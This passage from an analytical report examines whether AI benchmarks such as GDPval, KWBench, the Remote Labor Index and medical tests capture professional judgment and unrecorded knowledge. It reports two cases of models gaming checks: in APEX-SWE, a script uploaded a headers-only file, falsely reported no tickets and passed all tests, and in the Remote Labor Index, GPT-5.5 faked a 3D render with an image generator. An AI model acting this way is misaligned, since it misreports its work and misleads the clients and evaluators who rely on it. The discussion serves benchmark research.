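The rise from 48% to 85% shows rapid progress on well-specified digital tasks. In the two-gap formula, this progress mainly raises *r*, the success rate on tasks that need only recorded knowledge. If *u*, the success rate on all other tasks, rose more slowly, GDPval would overstate performance at work by more in 2026 than in 2025, even though the models had improved on both kinds of task.

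The public set is also too small to measure performance in a single profession. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the 220 tasks and had an LLM judge compare its work with experts' work. The judge rated the model as matching or beating the expert on three of the five tasks for lawyers, four of the five for nurse practitioners and one of the five for registered nurses. For law, the paper's 95% interval for this share ran from 20% to 100%.

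### Checking benchmarks against a list of work activities

Readers can learn little from an occupation's name about which parts of the job a benchmark represents. Hua and colleagues therefore built a list of activities that recur across occupations. They started from O\*NET's 18,796 task statements and kept 12,464, mostly by dropping occupations that need little preparation. Software grouped a narrower set of 8,372 statements into 108 clusters, and human reviewers sorted these into 18 activities. The largest is analysis, with 1,732 statements. Others include design, inspection, record-keeping, coordination and advising. Two reviewers matched all 18 labels correctly once they had the definitions, though the distinction between carrying out a procedure and keeping records was weak.

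The team then used the list to describe one public task from each of three benchmarks. The questions in OfficeQA Pro are about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins, and APEX-SWE is the software benchmark from the first section.

| Benchmark and task | Activities | What the graders or tests check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: build a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants | Design | Experts compare the whole tool with a professional's; a 54-point rubric covers presentation, topics and citations | The rubric does not check that the tool suits every type of applicant, as the prompt requires |
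| OfficeQA Pro: compare US defence spending in two years after adjusting for inflation | Record-keeping and analysis | The final number | Whether the model used the right bulletins and price index |
| APEX-SWE: upload a table of users | Carrying out a procedure and record-keeping | The script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place | Whether the uploaded rows match the original table |

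In the second and third cases, the score measures one activity and largely leaves out another. In OfficeQA Pro, a model could give the right number from memory without finding the records. In APEX-SWE, weak checks were most common where the output was large. Of the 13 tasks in which a model could alter established data and still pass, 11 required a collection of records. One script never contacted the ticketing system it was supposed to archive. It uploaded a file containing only column headings, reported that there were no tickets, and passed all 14 tests.

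Hua and colleagues call an omission an "evaluation gap" only if the task or the benchmark's own claims mention the requirement. A real grants office would need someone to sign off on the risk tool and archive it, but OpenAI's task does not mention this and OpenAI never claimed to test it. The team therefore calls this a "scope boundary" and considers the score valid for what OpenAI did claim. This is a fair way to judge benchmark makers, but it leaves out any requirement that nobody wrote down. An employer who uses the score as evidence about the whole job has to account for those requirements separately.

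The list gives a rough idea of what benchmarks limited to finished files may miss. Teaching, representing a client or organisation, coordination, advising and emergency response account for 2,647 of the 12,464 statements, or 21%. Much of this work involves dealing with other people, which GDPval excludes. The 21% figure does not measure the coverage gap, because the statements are not weighted by time or pay and some of the work, such as preparing a lesson, happens at a desk.

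A deeper problem with such comparisons is that O\*NET is itself a written record, and a fairly general one. Readers cannot tell from a statement that someone advises clients how much of the advice rests on knowledge the adviser has never put into words. Researchers can use O\*NET to show that a benchmark omits an activity, but not to show that the benchmark captures the judgment within an activity it includes.

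Benchmarks can agree with each other and still leave out the same parts of professional work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compares scores on synthetic tests for 43 occupations with GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation is 0.67, where 1 would mean that both put the occupations in the same order. The two benchmarks therefore detect some of the same differences between occupations, but both consist of written tasks and could miss whatever such tasks leave out.

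### What GDPWorks adds

Zeinali and colleagues also assembled GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that the data company Snorkel AI created. It adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44, among them bioinformatics scientists, environmental scientists and purchasing managers. Its tasks are longer, with a median estimate of 4.0 hours of expert time against 2.34 for GDPval, and they include more reference files, with a median of six against one. OpenAI's own median estimate for GDPval's public tasks was five hours, so such estimates depend heavily on who makes them. Some of the GDPWorks source material dates from 2026, so models are less likely to have seen it in training.

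Extra files make a task more like office work, because the model has to work out which document matters. But every task is still a written request with its sources attached, so GDPWorks expands coverage of recorded work much more than coverage of unrecorded work. The team has published no model results on it.

Each task also comes with two finished versions, one by an expert working alone and one by a different expert who used AI. Snorkel AI supplied the same pair for GDPval's public tasks, where GLM 5.2 matched or beat the experts who used AI about half as often as it did those who worked alone. Many professionals now use AI, so a win rate against unaided experts may overstate how well a model compares with current practice, for reasons unrelated to tacit knowledge.

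### Medicine and law

Medical benchmarks have moved closer to practice. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, traces the change from licensing-exam questions to simulated patient encounters, 300 tasks in an electronic health record, and 5,000 health conversations graded with physicians' rubrics. These formats include parts of the work that multiple-choice questions cannot, such as responding to a patient's own account or finding a result in a long file.

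The tasks that a benchmark labels as healthcare can be mainly paperwork. Many of *DAYJOB*'s healthcare tasks concern insurers, pharmacies, compliance and operations, and they call for documents such as chart notes and appeal letters. GDPval's healthcare sector consists of registered nurses, nurse practitioners, health-service managers, medical secretaries and office supervisors. A nurse who worked on GDPval said its tasks required "a keen ear for the physician's words", clinical accuracy and professional formatting.

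This is real work, and errors in it can harm patients. But a test built from charts can include only what somebody entered in a chart. If nobody recorded the cues the neonatal nurses relied on, a benchmark built from the babies' charts would contain no questions about those cues, however carefully doctors checked the answers.

Legal benchmarks can include more of the profession's work because so much of it consists of documents. A lawyer who assessed GDPval's legal tasks praised their ambiguous facts and mix of legal and business aims. Harvey, a legal AI company, has built a larger set of tasks. Artificial Analysis tests models on 120 of Harvey's private tasks across 24 practice areas, an average of five each. A model gets no credit for a document that contains a material fabrication, even if the document meets every criterion in the rubric.

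That rule tests whether a lawyer's work is faithful to the file, which matters a great deal in practice, but a negotiation or a client's hesitation on the telephone may never enter the file. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for models to memorise them, but it also prevents outside researchers from classifying the tasks and estimating *b*.

### How exam writers filter out disagreement

Exam-style benchmarks can leave out professional judgment even when their questions come from real cases. Each question on a professional exam usually needs one answer that the examiners can defend. A committee of experts checks the draft questions, and rewrites or drops a question if its members cannot agree on the answer. Examiners may also try out new questions on candidates without counting the marks. They have reason to suspect a question if strong candidates do no better on it than weak ones,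 or split evenly between two answers.

These precautions are sensible, because many disputed questions are badly written and nobody should fail an exam over one. But experts also disagree because a case is difficult. Two surgeons may disagree about whether to operate on a frail patient, and two lawyers about whether to settle a claim. A rule that requires agreement removes these cases along with the faulty questions.

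Keeping only the questions that experts agree on can sharply reduce the share that call for judgment. Suppose that 40% of draft questions call for judgment and the rest test facts. Five reviewers answer each draft independently, choosing the intended answer 95% of the time on factual questions and 70% of the time on questions of judgment. If the committee keeps only the questions on which all five choose the intended answer, it keeps 77% of the factual questions but only 17% of the judgment questions. The share that call for judgment falls from 40% to 13%. If the committee allowed one reviewer to dissent, the share would fall to 26%. These numbers are invented, but the share falls whenever experts agree less about judgment than about facts.

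An exam that drops questions on which experts disagree mainly loses cases in which experienced people weigh the same facts differently. It can still test tacit knowledge. For example, it would keep a question about a rash that dermatologists all recognise in a photograph, even if they couldn't say how they did it. It can also lose questions that don't depend on tacit knowledge, such as one on which two lawyers disagree for reasons that both can state.

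GDPval, by contrast, keeps tasks on which graders disagree. Graders choose between two pieces of work, and for the main results OpenAI averaged nine comparisons per task for each model, so disagreement on a task pulls the score towards the middle. Exam writers who wanted to keep their disputed questions would have to decide whether to reward the majority's answer, the most experienced reviewer's, or the one that turned out best for the patient or client. A model's success rate could depend on which rule they chose.

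## Tests that give the model less help in framing the problem

GDPval's task writers put the full context of each job into the prompt, so the model never had to work out what the job was. Professionals often have to work this out themselves. Researchers can test whether a model can do so by giving it the facts of a case without hints about which ones matter.

### Spotting the problem without a hint

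*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), released in April 2026, is a benchmark built for this purpose. Maloo, who works at Clio AI, drew 185 of its 223 tasks from real incidents in fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation and clinical pharmacy, and adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks, including GDPval. In a typical task, the model must write an assessment for a committee or an explanation for a vice-president, using spreadsheets, emails, contract extracts or meeting notes. These materials contain every fact a practitioner would need, but the model must recognize the type of problem without being told.

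Maloo also searched the files for accidental hints. One early file included a note describing some contract terms as "surprisingly loose", and the final version gives only the terms. Maloo reworded lines that stood out from the surrounding text, because models tend to focus on them. Every model could run code on every task, so arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain a failure.

The rubric for each task has about five core criteria, five for depth and five for excellence. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each one as a pass or a fail. A response that fails any core criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

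0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*,

where *g* is the share of depth criteria it meets and *i* the share of excellence criteria. A response that meets all the core criteria, three of the five for depth and two of the five for excellence therefore scores 0.71.

Maloo tested 16 models, running each three times and keeping the best run. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, meeting all the core criteria on 27.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 at 21.1%, GLM-5 Turbo at 20.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 15.7%. All 16 models failed the same 107 of the 223 tasks. When the eight leading models passed, their work was good, with average scores between 77% and 84%. Even on the tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, it met about 60% of the depth criteria. When it failed, it typically gave a thorough, well-presented answer that missed something Maloo considered essential.

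In one task, a company receives an acquisition offer. The buyer wants an answer within 48 hours, followed by 60 days of exclusivity, during which the seller may not negotiate with anyone else. Models tended to estimate the company's value from its expected future cash flows and compare that figure with the price. The expert reading starts from the buyer's reasons for setting such terms:

1. A rational buyer does not knowingly overpay, so the price is a lower limit on what the buyer thinks the company is worth.
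2. The seller cannot find out in 48 hours what anyone else would pay.
3. Exclusivity then stops the seller from using a rival bid as leverage.
4. A buyer who thought the price was already generous would have less reason to fear other bids, so the terms suggest that the buyer considers the company underpriced.

On this reading, the seller should probably ask for more time and look for other buyers, even if the cash-flow estimate makes the price look fair. Economists call the buyer's behaviour a signal, an action that reveals private information. Maloo reports that models explain signalling and similar ideas correctly when asked about them directly. The theory is in textbooks, so the models had the recorded knowledge but failed to identify it as relevant.

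Practitioners rarely explain how they notice such things, but those Maloo consulted could when asked about a particular case. KWBench therefore mostly tests knowledge that nobody had tried to state, and little that is tacit in the strict sense.

### How much the low pass rates show

Nobody knows how experienced professionals would score, so it is unclear whether a pass rate of 27.9% is poor. Maloo had practitioners review the scenarios and the reasoning behind the answers, but has not had any of them take the test. Three language models drafted each rubric, and Maloo, who works for an AI company, chose the final criteria. The benchmark therefore largely reflects one person's view of what matters in each case.

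Maloo also matched each scenario to a pattern from game theory, which can require the model to adopt one reading of an ambiguous situation. The acquisition deadline might reflect a board meeting or an expiring loan offer, and buyers often request exclusivity to avoid paying for lawyers and accountants while the seller talks to other bidders. But one core criterion Maloo describes requires the response to identify the offer as a signal of the buyer's valuation. A model that advised the seller to get more time and seek other bids, without giving that reason, would score zero even though its practical advice was good.

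All 16 models failed a task that asked for the goals of a performance improvement plan for a disruptive senior engineer. Three colleagues have left or transferred because of the engineer's behaviour, only the engineer understands three critical systems, and the engineer once sued a former employer for wrongful dismissal. Maloo's rubric treats the plan as a document that may end up in court. It requires written documentation of the critical systems, and goals that do not depend on colleagues' cooperation or a manager's opinion. Models proposed goals such as taking a constructive part in code reviews, and the engineer could blame hostile colleagues for any failure to meet them. That seems a real oversight. But the prompt asked only for the goals, and another core criterion requires the response to explain the risk of litigation, so a manager who drafted perfect goals without that explanation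 would also have scored zero.

Scoring a task as zero for one core failure has a large effect on the results. According to KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks*, Maloo's commentary on the scores, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 55 tasks by a single core criterion and GPT-5.4 failed 77. Forgiving one miss would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a pass rate of 53% and GPT-5.4 56%, reversing their order. The strict rule is reasonable where one mistake ruins the work, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous interaction, but harder to defend where the missing item is an explanation. The choice of judge also matters, since Maloo tried Claude Opus as the judge and found it too harsh.

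The two leading models passed only 26 of the same tasks, which Maloo takes as evidence that they recognise different kinds of problem. Random scoring errors usually make two models agree less, though Maloo argues that they would have made these two agree more. If the models' passes were unrelated, they would share about 13 tasks, so an overlap of 26 shows some common ability and a great deal of variation. Comparing the tasks that a single model passes on repeated runs would help separate chance from real differences between models. Total scores typically moved by only one to three points between runs, but the tasks a model passes can change even when its total is steady.

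The scores by category provide better evidence that recognising the problem is a separate difficulty. For the eight leading models together, Maloo gives pass rates of 75% on research and technical tasks, 67% on financial analysis, 25% on dealing with an adversary and zero on tasks about badly designed incentives. The models averaged only 17.8% each, so these figures seem to count a task as passed if any of the eight passed it. The zero rule applied equally to every category, so strict marking alone cannot explain the differences. But the adversarial tasks may be harder in other ways. Maloo proposes testing this by running them again with the type of problem stated in the prompt, but has not done so. Models would be failing to recognise the problem if the hint raised their scores sharply, and failing to solve it otherwise.

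Maloo's published results only cover models up to the first months of 2026, and developers have released much stronger ones since, including Claude Fable 5. In a related test called AA-Briefcase, models work through projects scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 had the best score but met every criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks. This standard is even stricter than KWBench's, since a single minor omission counts as a failure. AA-Briefcase also requires models to find facts in a mass of material, whereas KWBench's files are usually short. The result suggests that loosely framed work remained difficult for a newer model, but it does not replace a new KWBench score.

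### The same task with a shorter prompt

OpenAI ran an experiment closer to the one KWBench lacks, by giving GPT-5 two versions of the same tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower when it had to work these out than when it had the full prompts. The team says the model struggled in particular to figure out the context.

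The underlying tasks stayed the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall, though it might explain differences between KWBench's categories. But the short prompts left out several kinds of help at once. Without that help, a model has to search a spreadsheet for a figure and choose an approach, which may take professional judgment. It also has to work out the client's preferred format, which may be impossible to guess. GPT-5 already lost to human experts mainly because of formatting, and in a separate experiment, general instructions to check its files and layout raised its win rate by five percentage points. Part of the decline could therefore come from the missing formatting instructions rather than from poor judgment.

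The experiment also did not test professionals on the short prompts. They might have done worse too, or they might have asked the client a question, which GPT-5 could not do. If graders compared GPT-5's work with the experts' original deliverables, they compared it with work by people who had known the full context. The researchers used an earlier version of the public task set, so we cannot estimate the effect of the missing context by comparing these results with the model's main score.

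A fuller version would give both prompts to both groups. Suppose experts' success rate fell from 90% to 85% with the short prompt, while a model's fell from 80% to 55%. The model's additional 20-point drop would be good evidence that experts were supplying something the prompt left out. If both fell by 25 points, the short prompt would simply have left out information that the job requires.

### Giving credit when experts disagree

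Maloo's rubrics assume that experts would agree on the core of a good answer. Medical educators have the script concordance test for cases in which experts may disagree. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a way to assess how people interpret clinical data in ambiguous or uncertain situations. Candidates read a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment. They then receive one new piece of information and rate how it changes the likelihood of the diagnosis or the appropriateness of the treatment, usually on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), with 0 for no change.

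In an invented item, a man of 50 has suddenly become breathless. The doctor is considering a blood clot in the lung, and then learns that the man spent four hours in a car the day before. Ten experienced doctors answer the same question to set the marks. Six choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2. Each answer earns the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer, so +1 earns full credit, 0 earns half and +2 earns one sixth.

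| Answer | Doctors choosing it | Calculation | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 ÷ 6 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 ÷ 6 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 | 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 | 0.17 |

This scoring lets examiners reward a defensible minority view and keep questions that an ordinary exam committee would drop. It also means a good doctor will not usually score 100%. The ten panellists would average 0.77 on this item, so a candidate with 70% on a whole test of such items could be close to expert level. A candidate who always guessed the most popular answer would outscore the typical expert without necessarily being a better doctor.

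Scores on such tests rise with experience. Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues (2009), in *The script concordance test in radiation oncology*, gave one to 155 people and kept 70 of the original 90 questions for the analysis. Medical students averaged 51.6, residents (doctors in specialist training) 71.2 and qualified specialists 76.7. Most of the difference was between students and residents, and the scores of residents and specialists overlapped considerably. Still, the ordering supports the idea that the test measures something people learn through practice.

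In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, McCoy and colleagues used the format to compare language models with people. They collected 750 questions from ten sets used in different countries and specialties, nine of which had not been public. The human scores came from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients in American hospitals. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* gives the results for five of the ten models: 67.8% for OpenAI's o3, 63.9% for GPT-4o, 58.2% for o1-preview, 55.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 52.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. The models trained for step-by-step reasoning equalled or beat students on several tests, but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

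The models also scored well below what such models achieve on multiple-choice medical exams. That drop proves little, since experts do not score 100% on this format either. Comparing the models with people is more informative, because both answered the same kind of question under the same marking rule. The models did not rank near the top of the human range when judging how much a new finding should matter, as they had on exams.

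The models also ranked differently. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, found that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, although o1-preview usually did better on medical benchmarks. A benchmark that leaves little room for judgment could produce this sort of ranking error. This result does not show that training models to reason makes them worse at uncertain cases, since o3, which was also trained to reason, later ranked first.

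Much of the models' trouble came from overconfidence. They chose the ends of the scale too often and failed to recognise when new information should make no difference. In the invented item, a model that answered +2 would earn 0.17 even though seven of the ten doctors agreed with it about the direction. The model might have misjudged how much a car journey matters, or it might share the doctors' view but choose more extreme points on the scale to express it. Examiners could distinguish the two problems by marking direction separately from strength. If the models matched senior doctors when marked on direction alone, a short instruction about the scale might recover many of the lost marks. A model that revised its judgement where most doctors saw no reason to would have a more serious problem.

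The study tested models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may now match the senior doctors. But even a perfect score would show only that a model agreed with the panel. If the panel's doctors all gave too much weight to the same symptom, candidates who made the same mistake would gain marks for it.

### Removing the right answer from an exam

Multiple-choice questions give the model another kind of help, because the right answer is among the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this help in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in *JAMA Network Open*. They sampled 100 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical exams, and replaced each correct option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 cases, and the team ran six models on both versions of those questions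 in March and April 2025.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29, or from 81% to 43%. The medical facts had not changed, so Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned its way to the original answers should have coped with the new wording. They suggest that the models relied partly on familiar question-and-answer patterns.

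That may be right, but the new version is also harder. In the original, a candidate only has to see that reassurance is better than three or four alternatives. With reassurance removed, the candidate has to be sure that none of those alternatives is acceptable, and a doctor might hesitate too. The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from this added difficulty. The size of each drop is also uncertain because the test had 68 questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the 95% interval is about 3 to 19 percentage points.

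The experiment provides little evidence about unwritten professional judgment, because both versions depend on knowledge found in medical textbooks. It is relevant to the rival explanation that familiar exam questions inflate a model's score. Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models that Bedi and colleagues classed as reasoning models, so this inflation may have shrunk as such models became standard.

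### Starting a case with less information

Patients do not arrive with a complete file and a list of options, so early in a case doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain what they have seen so far. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study published in April 2026 that tested 21 models on this step as well as on the final diagnosis. Given comprehensive information, the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that they failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

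The fall from over 90% to under 20% reflects both less information and a harder task. Listing all the plausible conditions is harder than naming one, and markers can fault a list for a single omission. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that models depend on someone else to assemble the case. It also doesn't show how far doctors' scores would fall.

Another 2026 study, by Brodeur and colleagues in *Science*, included that comparison and suggested the opposite. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, on real emergency cases. allenlimd's critical letter about the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, notes that the model scored 67% at triage, when patients had just arrived, against 50% to 55% for two attending physicians. The model's lead was largest at this stage. By admission to hospital, when the full work-up was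 available, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The patients, physicians and model were the same throughout, and only the amount of information changed.

Two physicians are too few to represent a profession, and the letter raises other doubts about the study. Most of its experiments compared the model with doctors who had been scored earlier on different cases. But the emergency result shows a weakness in any test that measures only how much a model declines with less help. Doctors also find diagnosis harder when information is scarce, so a model can do much worse and still outperform the doctor on duty.

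### Making the model ask for what it needs

Microsoft went further and made the AI gather the information itself. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), starts with limited details of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it settles on a diagnosis. Several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and check the conclusion. The system also weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its cost. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the results appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and that the comparison group was general physicians.

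MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It did not order every available test, and Microsoft estimates that testing cost between a third and a half as much as with existing systems, according to a Korean news report, 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026).

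These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI does well only when someone has already selected the relevant facts. Choosing the next question is a large part of diagnosis, and experienced doctors often cannot explain how they choose. MAI-DxO chose questions well enough to outscore the physicians by 47 points on the hard cases and 33 points on the emergency cases.

But every case Microsoft's system faced called for a diagnosis, so it didn't have to identify the kind of problem. A model taking KWBench has to recognize that a request for a valuation is really a question about bargaining. Microsoft's engineers also supplied part of the method by having the system propose, debate and check its diagnoses. A single model left to choose its own approach might do worse. Engineers could build similar steps for an acquisition offer, for instance by having one AI adviser work out what the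 buyer wants, but that adviser would provide the hint that KWBench withholds.

The physicians' working conditions affect the size of the gap. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* covers a 2025 version of the test in which 21 generalists, working without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, solved 19.9% of the hard cases, while MAI-DxO solved 85%. In the *Science* study, physicians without references scored 22%, so references added about 14 points. The hard cases show that the system can outperform a generalist working alone on a rare disease, but they do not show how it compares with the specialists or teams who would normally take over such cases in a hospital. The emergency cases are a fairer test of generalists, and the system's lead there was still large.

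### What simulated patients leave out

Both sets of cases came from records, which limits what MAI-DxO's success can show. If a doctor asks about something the original team never checked, the file has no answer, and the simulated patient has to refuse or invent a result. The file also reflects the judgment of the people who wrote it. Staff record a symptom because they think it might matter, and they order an unusual scan because they already suspect something. An AI still has to think of requesting that scan, but the result is in the file only because a doctor already ordered it.

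People who knew the diagnosis have further edited the published cases. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, reports a concern about the study by Brodeur and colleagues that clinicians "clean up" the cases that go into benchmarks, which can make AI look better than it would with a real patient. The same concern applies here. A journal's hardest cases also each have a remarkable diagnosis, which most patients don't, so a system that leans towards rare diseases loses little on them. In an emergency department, the same tendency could lead to needless tests and frightened patients, which is one reason to give the 80% on ordinary cases more weight than the 83%.

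Simulated cases also give doctors less information than they would have with a real patient. MAI-DxO's physicians could not see how ill a patient looked or notice a hesitation before an answer, so they could not use unrecorded cues like those that alerted the neonatal nurses. The lack of such cues may explain some of their 53% failure rate on emergency cases, but the study cannot show how much. The study is mainly evidence about cases where recorded knowledge is enough.

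That evidence is still useful, because doctors do some of their work from records alone. A specialist who reviews a referral letter or gives a second opinion on a file has roughly the information that the simulation provides, so Microsoft's results bear quite directly on that work. They are weaker evidence about work at the bedside. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

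Researchers could also make the simulations more informative by asking the doctors and nurses treating each patient what they had noticed before the test results came back, while those results were still pending, and adding their observations to one copy of the file. Physicians and AI systems would then work through cases with and without the observations. If the observations helped both equally, they would be ordinary clinical information that any competent reader could use. If they helped only the physicians, the AI would lack the knowledge to interpret them, and a better chart would not bring it up to the physicians' level.

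## Finished office, legal and financial work graded by experts

Microsoft could check its system's diagnoses against the known answer to each case. A floor plan, a research article or a letter of tax advice has no answer key, so experts have to judge it, and they can reject it for a fault that the instructions didn't cover. Benchmarks graded by experts therefore come closer than exams to testing whether a model meets an expert standard.

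### Freelance projects judged as a client would

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed it with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers. The team recruited 358 freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. These freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours each on Upwork. The projects include architecture, animation, product design, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

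An AI agent receives the brief and the input files but cannot talk to the client. The team left out projects that required conversation or teamwork, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The professional who did each job also supplied the brief, so that it would contain enough information. Like GDPval, the index therefore does not test whether a model can find out what a client wants.

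Its grading leaves more room for unwritten standards. The team first tried a rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. It switched to an overall judgment, in which three evaluators, drawn from trained workers and subject experts, compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the human's. The failure of the rubrics suggests that evaluators noticed faults the rubric writers had not listed, though perhaps a better writer could have listed them.

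In October 2025 the agent Manus came first with an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus tended to succeed on cheaper projects. Professionals had charged $143,991 for the whole set, and the projects Manus succeeded on made up $1,720 of that, or 1.2%. The agents' successes included sound effects for a retro video game, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

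A month earlier, professionals had rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's GDPval deliverables as good as an expert's or better. The type of output probably explains much of the difference, since both benchmarks use samples of professional work and human judges. GDPval has many writing and administrative tasks, which AI models were already good at, while the Remote Labor Index includes many videos, 3D models and designs.

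Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a deliverable passed. Because nearly every deliverable failed, this figure gives little information about whether evaluators agree on which work is acceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03). If each accepted a random 40%, they would agree only 52% of the time, so inter-rater agreement becomes much more informative as models improve. The team expects agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex.

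### How many failures concern judgment

The team sorted the faults by grouping the written reasons that evaluators gave in roughly 400 assessments.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes; robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes; missing source files |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | Empty files; the wrong format |
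| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one deliverable can have several faults. Mazeika and colleagues do not give the overlaps, but they put every deliverable in at least one category. The shares for incomplete and corrupted work total 53.3%, so at least 46.7% of deliverables had neither fault and must have been poor in quality or inconsistent. At most 14.8% were inconsistent, so between 31.9% and 45.6% of all deliverables were complete and opened properly but were poor in quality.

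People could detect much of this bad work without professional judgment. Any client would reject a childlike drawing, and an agent can produce one because it draws badly, even if it knows what a good drawing looks like. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in projects with complex visuals or sound. Drawing well is a tacit skill in people, but a model can learn from the enormous number of good drawings on the internet. Missing *unrecorded* knowledge could therefore account for far less than a third of the failures, and the breakdown gives no minimum for its share.

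### The rise to 41%

The best automation rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also gives 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November figure, which is for Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

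A better setup accounts for part of the July rise. The Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second AI criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the agent revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others. The Center found that the critic improved results, but did not say by how much.

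Some of the July work looked better than it was. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model and faked the render with an image generator. Evaluators could notice this only by opening the 3D file. The Center also tested an LLM judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did. The Center thinks the judge overrated the new models because it could not reliably operate the software needed to inspect their work.

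Agents did about the same or slightly better on projects that took professionals longer. They could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Benchmark makers who want to test professional judgment therefore can't assume that longer tasks will be harder for models.

### Whether the gap can last

Suppose some of the projects need unrecorded knowledge and agents will always fail them. Their share of the total cannot be larger than the share that agents fail now. The October 2025 results put that maximum at 97.5%, so someone could still argue that almost all of this work was permanently out of reach. The maximum has since fallen quickly, and Fable 5.2's score puts it at 58.7%.

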